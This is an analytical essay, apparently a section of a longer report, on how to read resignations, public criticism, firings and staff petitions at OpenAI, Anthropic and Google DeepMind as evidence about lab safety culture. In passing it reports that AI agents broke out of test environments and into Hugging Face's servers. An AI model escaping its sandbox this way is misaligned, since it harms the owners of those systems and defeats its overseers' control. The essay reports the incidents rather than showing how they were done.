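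The signers mostly asked for permission to speak. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they wanted AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. They said little about what they would reveal with this protection.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) expressed frustration at the lack of specific complaints. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one in an accompanying New York Times article, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer also noted that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed to lack detail.

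### Accounts of events and judgements about a company

Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes a months-long campaign inside the company in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026). The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, which could include autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Turner wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says junior staff reviewed it but the senior staff never replied.

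Google signed its deal a few weeks later. Turner learned of it at 11:45 one night from a Signal group chat, and says Google never announced it internally.

Other people could confirm or deny most of this. Hassabis knows whether the proposal arrived, and thousands of employees know whether they received an announcement. One reliable witness can show that something happened, so if Turner is right about these events, it doesn't matter how unusual his opinions were at Google DeepMind.

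Generalising from the event introduces selection bias. Google might routinely ignore proposals like Turner's, or it might adopt most of them and have ignored this one because a large contract was at stake. In either case, the public would mostly hear about the proposals that failed.

Turner also draws conclusions from less evidence. He had lunch with Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and wanted Dean to threaten to leave if Google signed the contract. Turner says he is guessing that Dean never made the threat. If Dean had, Turner would expect the contract to contain at least some binding restrictions. The guess could easily be wrong, since Google might have signed without them despite the threat.

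Sharma's resignation letter from Anthropic is at the other extreme. He had led the company's Safeguards Research Team since it formed in early 2025, so he was well placed to know about safety problems. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore quotes his claim that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" and calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". The pressures might have led the company to skip tests, or only to the compromises people make in any busy workplace. The claim is too vague for Anthropic to refute or for outsiders to investigate.

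Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. He was judging the whole company, but he had run the team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and would have known what resources it received and how that changed. His complaint is therefore good evidence about how OpenAI treated that team. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI tested its products, because other people did that work.

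Some warnings from former employees can be mistaken for criticism of their lab. Dex Hunter-Torricke, who used to lead communications at Google DeepMind, wrote that "the path we are currently on leads to disaster". According to City AM's *Ex-Deepmind executive adds to wave of stark AI warnings*, he meant that governments were unprepared for an economy divided between people who control AI and people it displaces. He might still think Google DeepMind is a very well-run company, so it would be a mistake to count his essay as part of a "wave" of insider criticism.

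### What Jacob Coxon alleged

Coxon made several kinds of claim in the thread announcing his resignation. *A gamble with our lives* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that he was 27 and leaving the industry altogether, so he was not advertising a new AI company.

He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", but he criticised them for different reasons. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He said they believed they had to build the technology themselves because no rival would behave as responsibly.

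Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" and objected to a private company's employees starting it over their internal messaging system. According to The Pioneer's *AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), he also alleged that executives and researchers speak in measured terms publicly while some privately have serious fears. He wanted the big American labs to agree on ways to slow down or coordinate, and he asked researchers whether they should start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of how it works.

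According to Stanciuc's summary, he argued that both labs' safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure the labs are under.

The day after he resigned, Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He also thought Anthropic's people were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead.

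Taking Coxon's resignation as proof that Anthropic had cut corners contradicts his own account. Mills's headline called him a whistleblower. Under Near and Miceli's definition, he is one only if taking part in the race is an illegitimate practice, which he and Anthropic disagree about.

Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic, and most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. Four months is long enough to learn what colleagues discuss informally, and several of them confirmed publicly that they shared his fears. But it gives little chance to see how a company behaves when a safety test goes badly just before a launch, and a pre-training researcher might not see this even after several years. His statement that he saw no compromise is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. His knowledge was recent, though, while many of the better-known critics of OpenAI described the company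 when it was a fraction of its later size.

His account is strongest on what people at Anthropic believed, weaker on how the company behaved, and weakest on what it would do in the future, which was the reason he gave for leaving.

### Why one resignation drowned out the others

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Leike's post in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg. Sharma's letter drew about a million in its first 48 hours and more than 14 million within two weeks, according to Rubacek's *The World Is In Peril* (2026). X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who saw each post is probably much lower.

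If these figures are right, the three posts got about 135 million views, 85 percent of them for Coxon's. Counting critics gives Coxon and Leike equal weight, but people who form their impression from what they happen to see on X will have seen Coxon's post about 19 times as often as Leike's.

Lichtenberg attributes much of this extra weight to timing. Coxon's warning reached people who were already worried. Polls had found the public turning against data centers in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned, and by September 64 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disapproved of building them rapidly. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had also both admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. How much each person knew explains little of the difference, since Leike and Sharma had both led safety teams and worked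 at their labs for years.

Chance probably helped too. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of *availability cascades*, in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, and so repeat it more. A small early advantage, such as one famous account sharing a post in its first hour, can then greatly increase how far the claim spreads. The theory applies equally to true and false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

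Dramatic public statements also get more attention than detailed criticism. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI quietly after sending colleagues an internal message. According to Landymore, he accused the company of turning his research team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research critical of AI's negative effects. This charge is more specific than anything Landymore quotes from Sharma's letter, but Cunningham made it to colleagues, and few outsiders have heard of it. René Mayrhofer's letter about Google's military contracts was also internal, and became public because Business Insider saw a copy, according to TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. Many similar letters may never have leaked.

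People who are thinking about resigning can see which posts spread. Landymore suspects that some public resignations are partly advertisements for the person's next venture, and notes that a few loaded hints can generate headlines. This doesn't fit everyone in the table, since Turner wrote that he was unemployed and Sharma planned to study poetry. But even a sincere critic who wants to be heard has a reason to bring up human extinction before the details of a testing dispute.

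### How many people left without criticising

To judge how unusual the critics are, outsiders need to know how many people leave. The best public figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported how many people each lab hired for every one who left:

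| Lab | Period | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 |

Ratios of hires to departures depend on hiring as much as on leaving, although they are often treated as retention figures. If two labs each lose ten of their 100 employees, and one hires 100 people while the other hires 20, their ratios will be 10 and 2 even though employees left both at the same rate.

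Growth figures make it possible to separate hiring from departures. Zeki found that OpenAI's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 97 percent a year. OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left, a net gain of 4.7 per departure, so for every 100 staff at the start of the year it lost about 97 ÷ 4.7, or 21. Anthropic's staff grew by about 152 percent a year, with a net gain of about 21 people per departure, so it lost about 152 ÷ 21, or 7, for every 100.

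These estimates are rough because they combine average growth since 2022 with ratios for 2025. The method does not work for Google DeepMind, whose ratio fell from about 12 to about 2 in three years.

OpenAI seems to have lost technical staff at about three times Anthropic's rate. Nolan's article on Coxon noted that Anthropic had largely avoided public rebukes from departing researchers, and that most such rebukes targeted OpenAI. Anthropic's staff may have had less to complain about, or the company may just have had fewer former employees. If one leaver in 50 criticises their lab publicly, a lab that loses 210 people will have about four critics and a lab that loses 70 will have one or two, even if the leavers are equally unhappy.

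Most researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year before August 2026 went to its rivals: 25 percent joined Anthropic, 21 percent joined Meta and 14 percent joined OpenAI. They evidently did not think working at a frontier lab was wrong. Some may have objected to Google in particular and picked a lab they considered safer, as Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. But the current and former staff who spoke to Nolan mentioned large pay offers, shares in companies about to list, low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. People with that last complaint probably wanted Google to go faster, which is the opposite of what Coxon wanted. Only five people gave these reasons, though, and they too had chosen to talk to a journalist.

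Many of the most senior people to leave have not criticised anyone. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI in June 2026, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic two days later. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described both as straightforward moves between labs. Jumper thanked Hassabis for taking a chance on him early in his career, according to Search Engine Journal. A polite farewell is weak evidence that someone was happy, because people are polite when they leave almost any job. The same Axios article called Barret Zoph's second departure from OpenAI unexplained. In February, so many people announced they had left xAI that Axios joked about the difficulty of keeping up.

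Jeff Dean is harder to classify because outsiders could count him as a dissenter, an entrepreneur or both. He had publicly opposed using AI for autonomous weapons and signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. In August 2026, a few months after Google signed its own deal, he left with several colleagues to found a startup. In an update to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), the longer version of his essay, Turner welcomed this as honouring Dean's 2018 pledge not to support autonomous weapons, but acknowledged that no public information showed Dean had left because of the deal.

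### Whether dissenters leave at a higher rate

The table shows that some employees leave because they disagree with their lab. Turner, Mayrhofer and Coxon all gave this reason, and there is little reason to doubt them. But the table can't show whether employees who disagree leave at a higher rate than their colleagues, because very different exit rates could produce the same list of critics.

Suppose that 10 percent of a lab's employees leave in a year and ten of them criticise it publicly. Suppose also that one in five worried leavers speaks publicly, so fifty worried employees left. If the lab had 250 worried employees at the start of the year, 20 percent of them left, which is twice the overall rate. If it had 1,000, only 5 percent left, which is half the overall rate. Outsiders don't know how many employees were worried or what share of the worried leavers spoke publicly.

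We rarely know how many employees share a public critic's objections, but Google's Pentagon deal provides a rough figure. *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that about 600 Google employees had opposed the agreement. If 12 of them had publicly resigned over it, that would be 2 percent, a smaller share than most companies lose in an ordinary year. The great majority of the objectors did not resign in public protest, though others may have left quietly, and many more employees may have objected without telling anyone. A better test would be to check what share of the 600 had left a year later, and compare it with the share among colleagues in similar jobs who had not objected.

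In May 2024, Leike and a handful of other safety staff left OpenAI within weeks of one another, soon after Sutskever. These departures look like a cluster, but it is hard to tell whether they were unusual because nobody has published annual figures for how many people join and leave each lab's safety teams. Staff lists can also mislead. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs division. A comparison of the lab's safety staff before and after the move would show 90 people missing, even if all of them still worked for Google. OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team in February 2026, and anyone on the team who left afterwards may have been objecting to something or may just have lost their role.

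The labs' personnel departments could supply much of the missing information, since they know who left, when, from which team and for which new employer. They know less about what these people thought, because people are not very frank in exit interviews. A staff survey would help only if it recorded opinions before people left.

Even complete figures for one team would leave a lot of uncertainty about whether its members leave faster than other employees. A 90-person safety team with the company-wide departure rate of 10 percent a year would lose nine people on average, but by chance it could lose anywhere from about four to 15 in a given year. If its members were leaving one and a half times as fast as everyone else, the team would lose 13 or 14 on average, which is still within that range. Detecting a difference of that size would take several years of records, or records from several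 labs.

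## Current employees who speak in their own names

Some people criticise a lab while still working there, so a list of departed critics would leave them out. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, at least three of his former colleagues publicly backed his account under their own names.

### What Coxon's colleagues wrote

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Nolan reported that Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

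Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a longer thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years. In his view, they continue because of commercial incentives and because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise win the race. He described the plan, as far as one exists, as making AIs that can align their successors better than people can align today's models. He also wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and linked to the Pacing the Frontier letter, which he had signed. Lichtenberg reported that a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

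Hubinger's remark is strong evidence that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. As head of alignment science, he would almost certainly know of one, and he denied having one while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. His "we" is harder to interpret, because it could mean his team, the company's leaders or most of the staff. The claim that AI "could" kill everyone is also vague, since someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could agree with it.

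### What three people can show about 5,000

Hubinger, Marks and Benton chose to post that they agreed with Coxon, and they could have done so even if nobody else among Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees agreed. If three employees had instead been picked at random and all had agreed, outsiders could be 95 percent confident that at least 37 percent of the staff did. With any smaller share, all three would agree less than 5 percent of the time.

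All three also work on safety, so their posts are little evidence of what the sales staff or the engineers who run the data centers think. They were also not speaking independently, since whoever posted first made it safer for the others. Lichtenberg warns that such a cascade can make agreement look much wider than it is.

Marks claimed, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If so, that is a reason not to generalise from team leaders. Suppose a lab has 100 senior, 900 mid-level and 4,000 junior employees, and that 80, 50 and 20 percent of them, respectively, are seriously worried. Then 1,330 of the 5,000 employees, or 27 percent, are worried, but someone who heard only from senior staff would guess 80 percent.

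Marks gave no figures, and he may know the views of other team leaders better than those of junior staff. If he is right that senior staff are more worried, one possible reason is that they were already worried when they joined. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and people who joined early have had longer to rise. Another possible reason is that senior staff see more, such as test results for unreleased models, and find it alarming. The second explanation should trouble outsiders more. A lab could check by following people who joined in the same year and seeing whether those it promoted became more worried.

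### Other employees, critical and favorable

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post the day before Coxon spoke out, calling it risky to race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself. According to Nolan, he favored both voluntary steps by the labs to slow down and binding rules that might make all of them do so.

The radio station KFGO described Hieu Pham's February post about AI's "existential threat" as alluding to widespread job loss, although the post sounds like a warning about extinction. It may therefore not belong in the same count as Hubinger's.

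The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was still working at OpenAI in 2024 when he blogged about the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that Leike's departure had shocked him and that the company was splitting up the two men's team, which included Aaronson. His two-year leave from his university was due to end that summer, so his career depended little on OpenAI.

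At Google, Neel Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter by name, and Jeff Dean opposed autonomous weapons while he was chief scientist.

Most of these people talked about the technology, the industry or the rules they wanted. Hardly any accused their own employer of a specific failure, the kind of claim most likely to involve confidential information.

Favorable accounts from current staff often come from managers. Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasarala, said the company encourages employees to challenge its chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly on Slack, according to AllMind's *'Argue with Dario'*. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei has described himself as "unfiltered" with staff, in contrast to "the kind of defensive communication that often is necessary in public".

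Both men may well be right, but they have an interest in making the company sound open, and they were describing arguments inside it. An employee could disagree with Amodei on Slack every week without the public hearing about it, and managers may allow such disagreement partly because they expect it to stay private.

### What the labs let staff post

Outsiders do not seem to have access to the labs' written rules on public posts by staff. Employees' comments about their own posts give a partial picture of these rules.

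Marks noted that he was not writing on Anthropic's behalf, which suggests that staff can post personal opinions about AI risk, at least if they make clear that the opinions are their own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in a long post that he was joining Anthropic, and included his views on safety-minded people working at AI companies. He stressed that he spoke only for himself, but he showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. He did not say whether the company required this. If employees commonly show their posts to communications staff first, a lab could soften criticism without forbidding it.

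AI labs may restrict research papers more tightly than personal posts. Miles Brundage, who led an OpenAI team that studied how to prepare for human-level AI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. Google DeepMind staff in London made a similar complaint in 2026.

Brundage said he also left because he wanted to warn people that AI's dangers were urgent, and thought that such claims "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". Resigning can therefore make a warning more believable as well as safer to give. Some people who could have spoken while employed may leave first for that reason, which would make current staff look less worried than they are.

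Labs also control who meets reporters. In *Notes on Anthropic*, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe describes companies herding visiting reporters around to prevent unauthorised contact with staff. Meta once asked Manthorpe to sign an NDA and, when Manthorpe refused, handed over a more conspicuous lanyard. At Code with Claude, an Anthropic event, reporters could wander around and talk to researchers. This is one journalist's experience, and Anthropic presumably had some say in which researchers attended.

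### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers that summer. Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

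OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI alleged a pattern of violations but gave no details. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

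The three replied in posts on X and in a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he kept his managers informed |
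| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported her mistake within minutes |

In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" until the week of the firings. They said OpenAI's statements since then, inside and outside the company, had made their former colleagues afraid. They denied leaking a story about one of OpenAI's models to The Information, a technology news site. They also asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

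None of the three says that OpenAI fired them for a public statement. The dispute is mainly about who could see or share which information, although Balesni believes OpenAI really fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Both sides could be sincere about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter says the company was still developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way.

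OpenAI's statements leave METR's role unclear. The company did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Fortune. But it told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, according to Huo, which suggests that some of it involved that work. OpenAI could clear up part of the dispute by publishing the policies with their dates, even if it kept the personnel files private.

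The letter is fairly good evidence that OpenAI used to be open to internal disagreement, because people rarely praise a company that has just fired them. But praising the old culture also made the dismissals look like a sharper break from it. Wang was less positive about the past in her own posts, writing that the three "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances".

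Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, gives a similar account. OpenAI's main official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a document with outside researchers. He says the company told him that a memo he had written about security was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning.

The claim that colleagues were now afraid is weaker evidence, since the three no longer worked there and had to rely on what others told them. Nobody seems to have published data on whether OpenAI's staff spoke less afterwards. One could count signed posts about safety by OpenAI employees before and after October, and compare the change with that at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But a count would miss much of what the letter warned about, such as a researcher deciding not to call METR.

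### Tolerance or unusual standing

Hubinger's post may show that Anthropic tolerates dissent, so an employee can say publicly that the company has no plan for superintelligence without being punished. Or perhaps Hubinger could say so safely only because he leads a team the company needs and could easily find another job, in which case a junior engineer on a work visa could not safely say the same thing.

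The named speakers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind give the second reading some support. Pachocki and Dean were chief scientists, and Aaronson had a university post to return to. But not everyone with high standing feels free to speak. According to Lichtenberg, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous AI researchers, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk openly about the technology's risks.

A lab's reaction depends on what employees say as well as who they are. A lab that warns of existential risks in its own prospectus might accept posts about extinction from any employee and still punish one who writes that a manager skipped a test.

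To separate a company's tolerance from an employee's standing, outsiders would need to know how often equally worried senior and junior employees speak publicly. In the example of the lab with 5,000 staff, 80 senior and 800 junior employees are worried. If four of the senior employees speak publicly, 40 of the junior ones would have to speak to match that 5 percent rate. If only two junior employees do, rank probably matters, though junior staff may also know less or doubt that anyone would listen. The count should include posts that got no news coverage, because journalists prefer to quote team leaders.

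It would also help to know what happens to employees after they speak. A lab could compare their promotions, pay and access to sensitive projects a year later with those of similar colleagues who kept quiet. Outsiders can usually see only whether someone has left.

The October dismissals do not settle the question. Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy, and Balesni says he coordinated his work with board members and top executives. If the researchers' account is right, even their standing in the company did not protect them, but we can learn little about dissent from the case if OpenAI's account is right. We would learn more from a junior employee who publicly criticises a specific decision by the lab, reveals nothing confidential, and still works there a year later.

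## Mass statements signed by current employees

When Hubinger, Marks and Benton backed Coxon's account of Anthropic, outsiders could not tell how many other employees agreed. With a petition, outsiders can calculate the *signing rate*, which is the number of employees who signed divided by the number who could have signed. The higher the rate, the less the unknown views of those who didn't sign can change an estimate of what the whole staff thinks.

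Let s be the signing rate, a the share of signers who really hold the view in the statement, and b the share of non-signers who hold it. Then

prevalence = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If 97 percent of a lab's staff sign a statement, the views of the rest can change the share of staff who agree with it by at most three percentage points, so the main uncertainty is whether the signers meant it. If only 10 percent sign, the share who agree could be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent, even if every signer meant it.

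### OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday, employees had sent the directors a letter calling them "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and demanding that they reinstate Altman and resign. If the board refused, the signers "may choose to" leave, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, wording that did not commit anyone to leaving. Microsoft had offered a job to any employee who followed Altman there.

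Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that about 500 people, including several executives, signed at the outset, and that the total passed 700 by Monday afternoon. The Decoder (2023) reported totals that employees posted during the day, first about 650 and then 730. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). That is 97 percent, though people often remember it as nine in ten.

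The early signatures made it safer for others to sign, as in Granovetter's threshold model, and riskier not to. Once 700 people had signed, one more name would hardly affect the board's decision, but Altman might soon be back in charge and could easily find out whose names were missing. The last few dozen signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what the signers thought than the early ones.

The letter may not have been entirely the staff's own work. A journalist at Fortune (2023) understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft it. These investors could have lost their whole investment if Altman and his staff had moved to Microsoft.

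Employees also had a lot of money at stake. They were in the middle of a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion and was due to end in early December. Fortune called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises Business Insider's later interviews with current and former staff. A typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and one employee doubted that it would compensate them for the OpenAI shares they would lose.

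Some of these employees said they felt pressure to sign. One conceded that Altman was "not the best CEO" but pointed to the millions of dollars at stake, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). A former employee called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Nobody knows how many signed under pressure. One person who knew several people who had done so guessed that they were a minority, but added that people who sign out of fear rarely admit it to acquaintances.

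Some signers held work visas that they could lose if they had to quit. Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, took their willingness to sign anyway as evidence of how much loyalty Altman inspired. It may be, but these employees could also have lost their jobs and visas if OpenAI had collapsed. If they expected the bluff to work, signing may have looked like the best way to keep both.

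### Whether the letter shows that staff were content

The letter that 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed was about the board's competence and Altman's job. It did not cover whether managers listened to objections or gave safety tests enough time, so the signing rate does not prove that staff were happy with how the company worked.

Unhappy employees had most of the same reasons to sign as happy ones. If 99 percent of happy employees and 90 percent of unhappy ones signed, an overall rate of 97 percent would mean that 22 percent of the staff were unhappy. If 96 percent of unhappy employees signed instead, the same overall rate would mean that two-thirds of the staff were unhappy. Outsiders do not know the signing rates of the two groups, so they cannot work out from the total how many employees were unhappy.

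Ilya Sutskever signed the letter demanding that OpenAI's board resign, although he was a director and had taken part in firing Altman. He had assembled seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman should not run OpenAI, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*. After the firing, he came under growing pressure from staff over the weekend and apologised publicly before signing. His signature does not establish that he supported Altman. He may have changed his mind, or he may have decided that losing the company would be worse than keeping Altman.

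Other signers seem to have feared for the company's survival. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that there was no support for the suggestion that employees had acted only for money. A former employee who had signed called this a lie, saying that people stood to make millions of dollars from the share sale. But the former employee also said that many colleagues did not much trust Altman and signed because they thought the company would otherwise die. This account undermines the idea that signers were devoted to Altman, but it also suggests that they had a motive besides money.

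At least one group of researchers signed at a much lower rate. When about 90 percent of the staff had signed, someone on an online forum checked the list for the ten people who wrote an OpenAI paper on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. One had already left the company, and only five of the other nine had signed.

If each of the nine had independently had a 90 percent chance of signing, the chance of five or fewer signatures would have been less than 1 percent. But people notice unusual groups and ignore ordinary ones. If OpenAI's whole staff had been split at random into 85 groups of nine, the chance that at least one group had five or fewer signers would have been about even. The nine also worked together and may have influenced one another, and some may have signed later that day. Still, interpretability is often part of safety research, so this is one of the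 groups in which outsiders might have expected doubts about Altman.

The letter is good evidence that nearly all employees preferred Altman's return to what they expected without him, which was losing their shares and perhaps the company. An employee could prefer his return for that reason and still think OpenAI was careless about safety.

### Three later statements

In September 2024, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that would also have protected whistleblowers at AI companies. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as helping people obtain biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these risks. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) named some of the signers,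 including Jan Leike, but not the organisers, and did not report how anyone had checked the signatures.

OpenAI opposed the bill, so its current employees who signed were publicly disagreeing with their employer. Other signers took less of a risk. Anthropic had obtained amendments to the bill and declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version, according to Fortune (2024). xAI's head of legal also signed, but xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed the bill. California's governor vetoed the bill three weeks after the statement appeared.

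"We Will Not Be Divided" appeared in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models. In it, staff at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to refuse to let the military use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". Lee (2026) reported that the organisers verified signers and let them hide their names from the public, but did not say who the organisers were. The statement described the Pentagon as trying to divide the companies through fear that one of them would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

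The statement had more than 200 signers when it first made the news in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that 573 current Google employees and 93 current OpenAI employees had signed by 28 February. The total was nearly 900 when Fortune (2026) reported on the statement in March.

Employees could sign without opposing management. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was seeking a Pentagon contract with the same limits that Anthropic wanted, according to The Decoder. More than 100 of Google's AI employees sent a separate letter to Jeff Dean, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. They may have been trying to strengthen Dean's position within Google as much as to protest against the company.

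"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The statement warned that AI which automates AI research might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control" it. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but it asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

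The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder. A copy of the list from the day the statement came out, posted in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Two days later the statement had 1,273 verified signers, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). One OpenAI employee, known online as roon, signed under a real name, but the organisers preferred to print the nickname.

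OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed this statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. So the statement was not a staff revolt against employers, at least at these two companies.

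### Signing rates by lab

Andrew Trask calculated signing rates for "Pacing the Frontier" on the evening it came out, using headcounts from LinkedIn. Zvi reposted the rates in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The table compares them with rates for the other statements, which are based on Lee's figure for Google's whole workforce and OpenAI's headcount in March 2026. The table omits the SB 1047 statement because Axios gave only one total for current and former staff of several companies.

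| Statement | Lab | Signers | Headcount | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | OpenAI | 747 | 770 | 97% |
| We Will Not Be Divided, 2026 | OpenAI | 93 | About 4,500 | 2% |
| We Will Not Be Divided, 2026 | Google | 573 | About 187,000 | 0.3% |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

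The rates for 2026 depend heavily on the headcounts. LinkedIn's number for Anthropic is close to the company's own count two months later. Its number for OpenAI looks much too high, since it exceeds even the roughly 8,000 employees the company planned to have that year. LinkedIn relies on what people write in their profiles, so it may count contractors and people who have left. OpenAI's signing rate would be 4.4 percent with 8,000 employees and 7.8 percent with 4,500. Anthropic's staff may therefore have signed at anywhere from slightly above OpenAI's rate to three times that rate.

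Google's rates are even less certain. Trask's calculation uses a headcount of 10,219, a small part of Google's workforce, but the signers included people from elsewhere in the company, such as a security executive at Google Cloud. Dividing by all 187,000 employees gives 0.1 percent. For "We Will Not Be Divided", using the smaller headcount would raise Google's rate from 0.3 to 5.6 percent. The right denominator is the number of people who knew about the statement and could have signed it, but only the organisers could estimate that.

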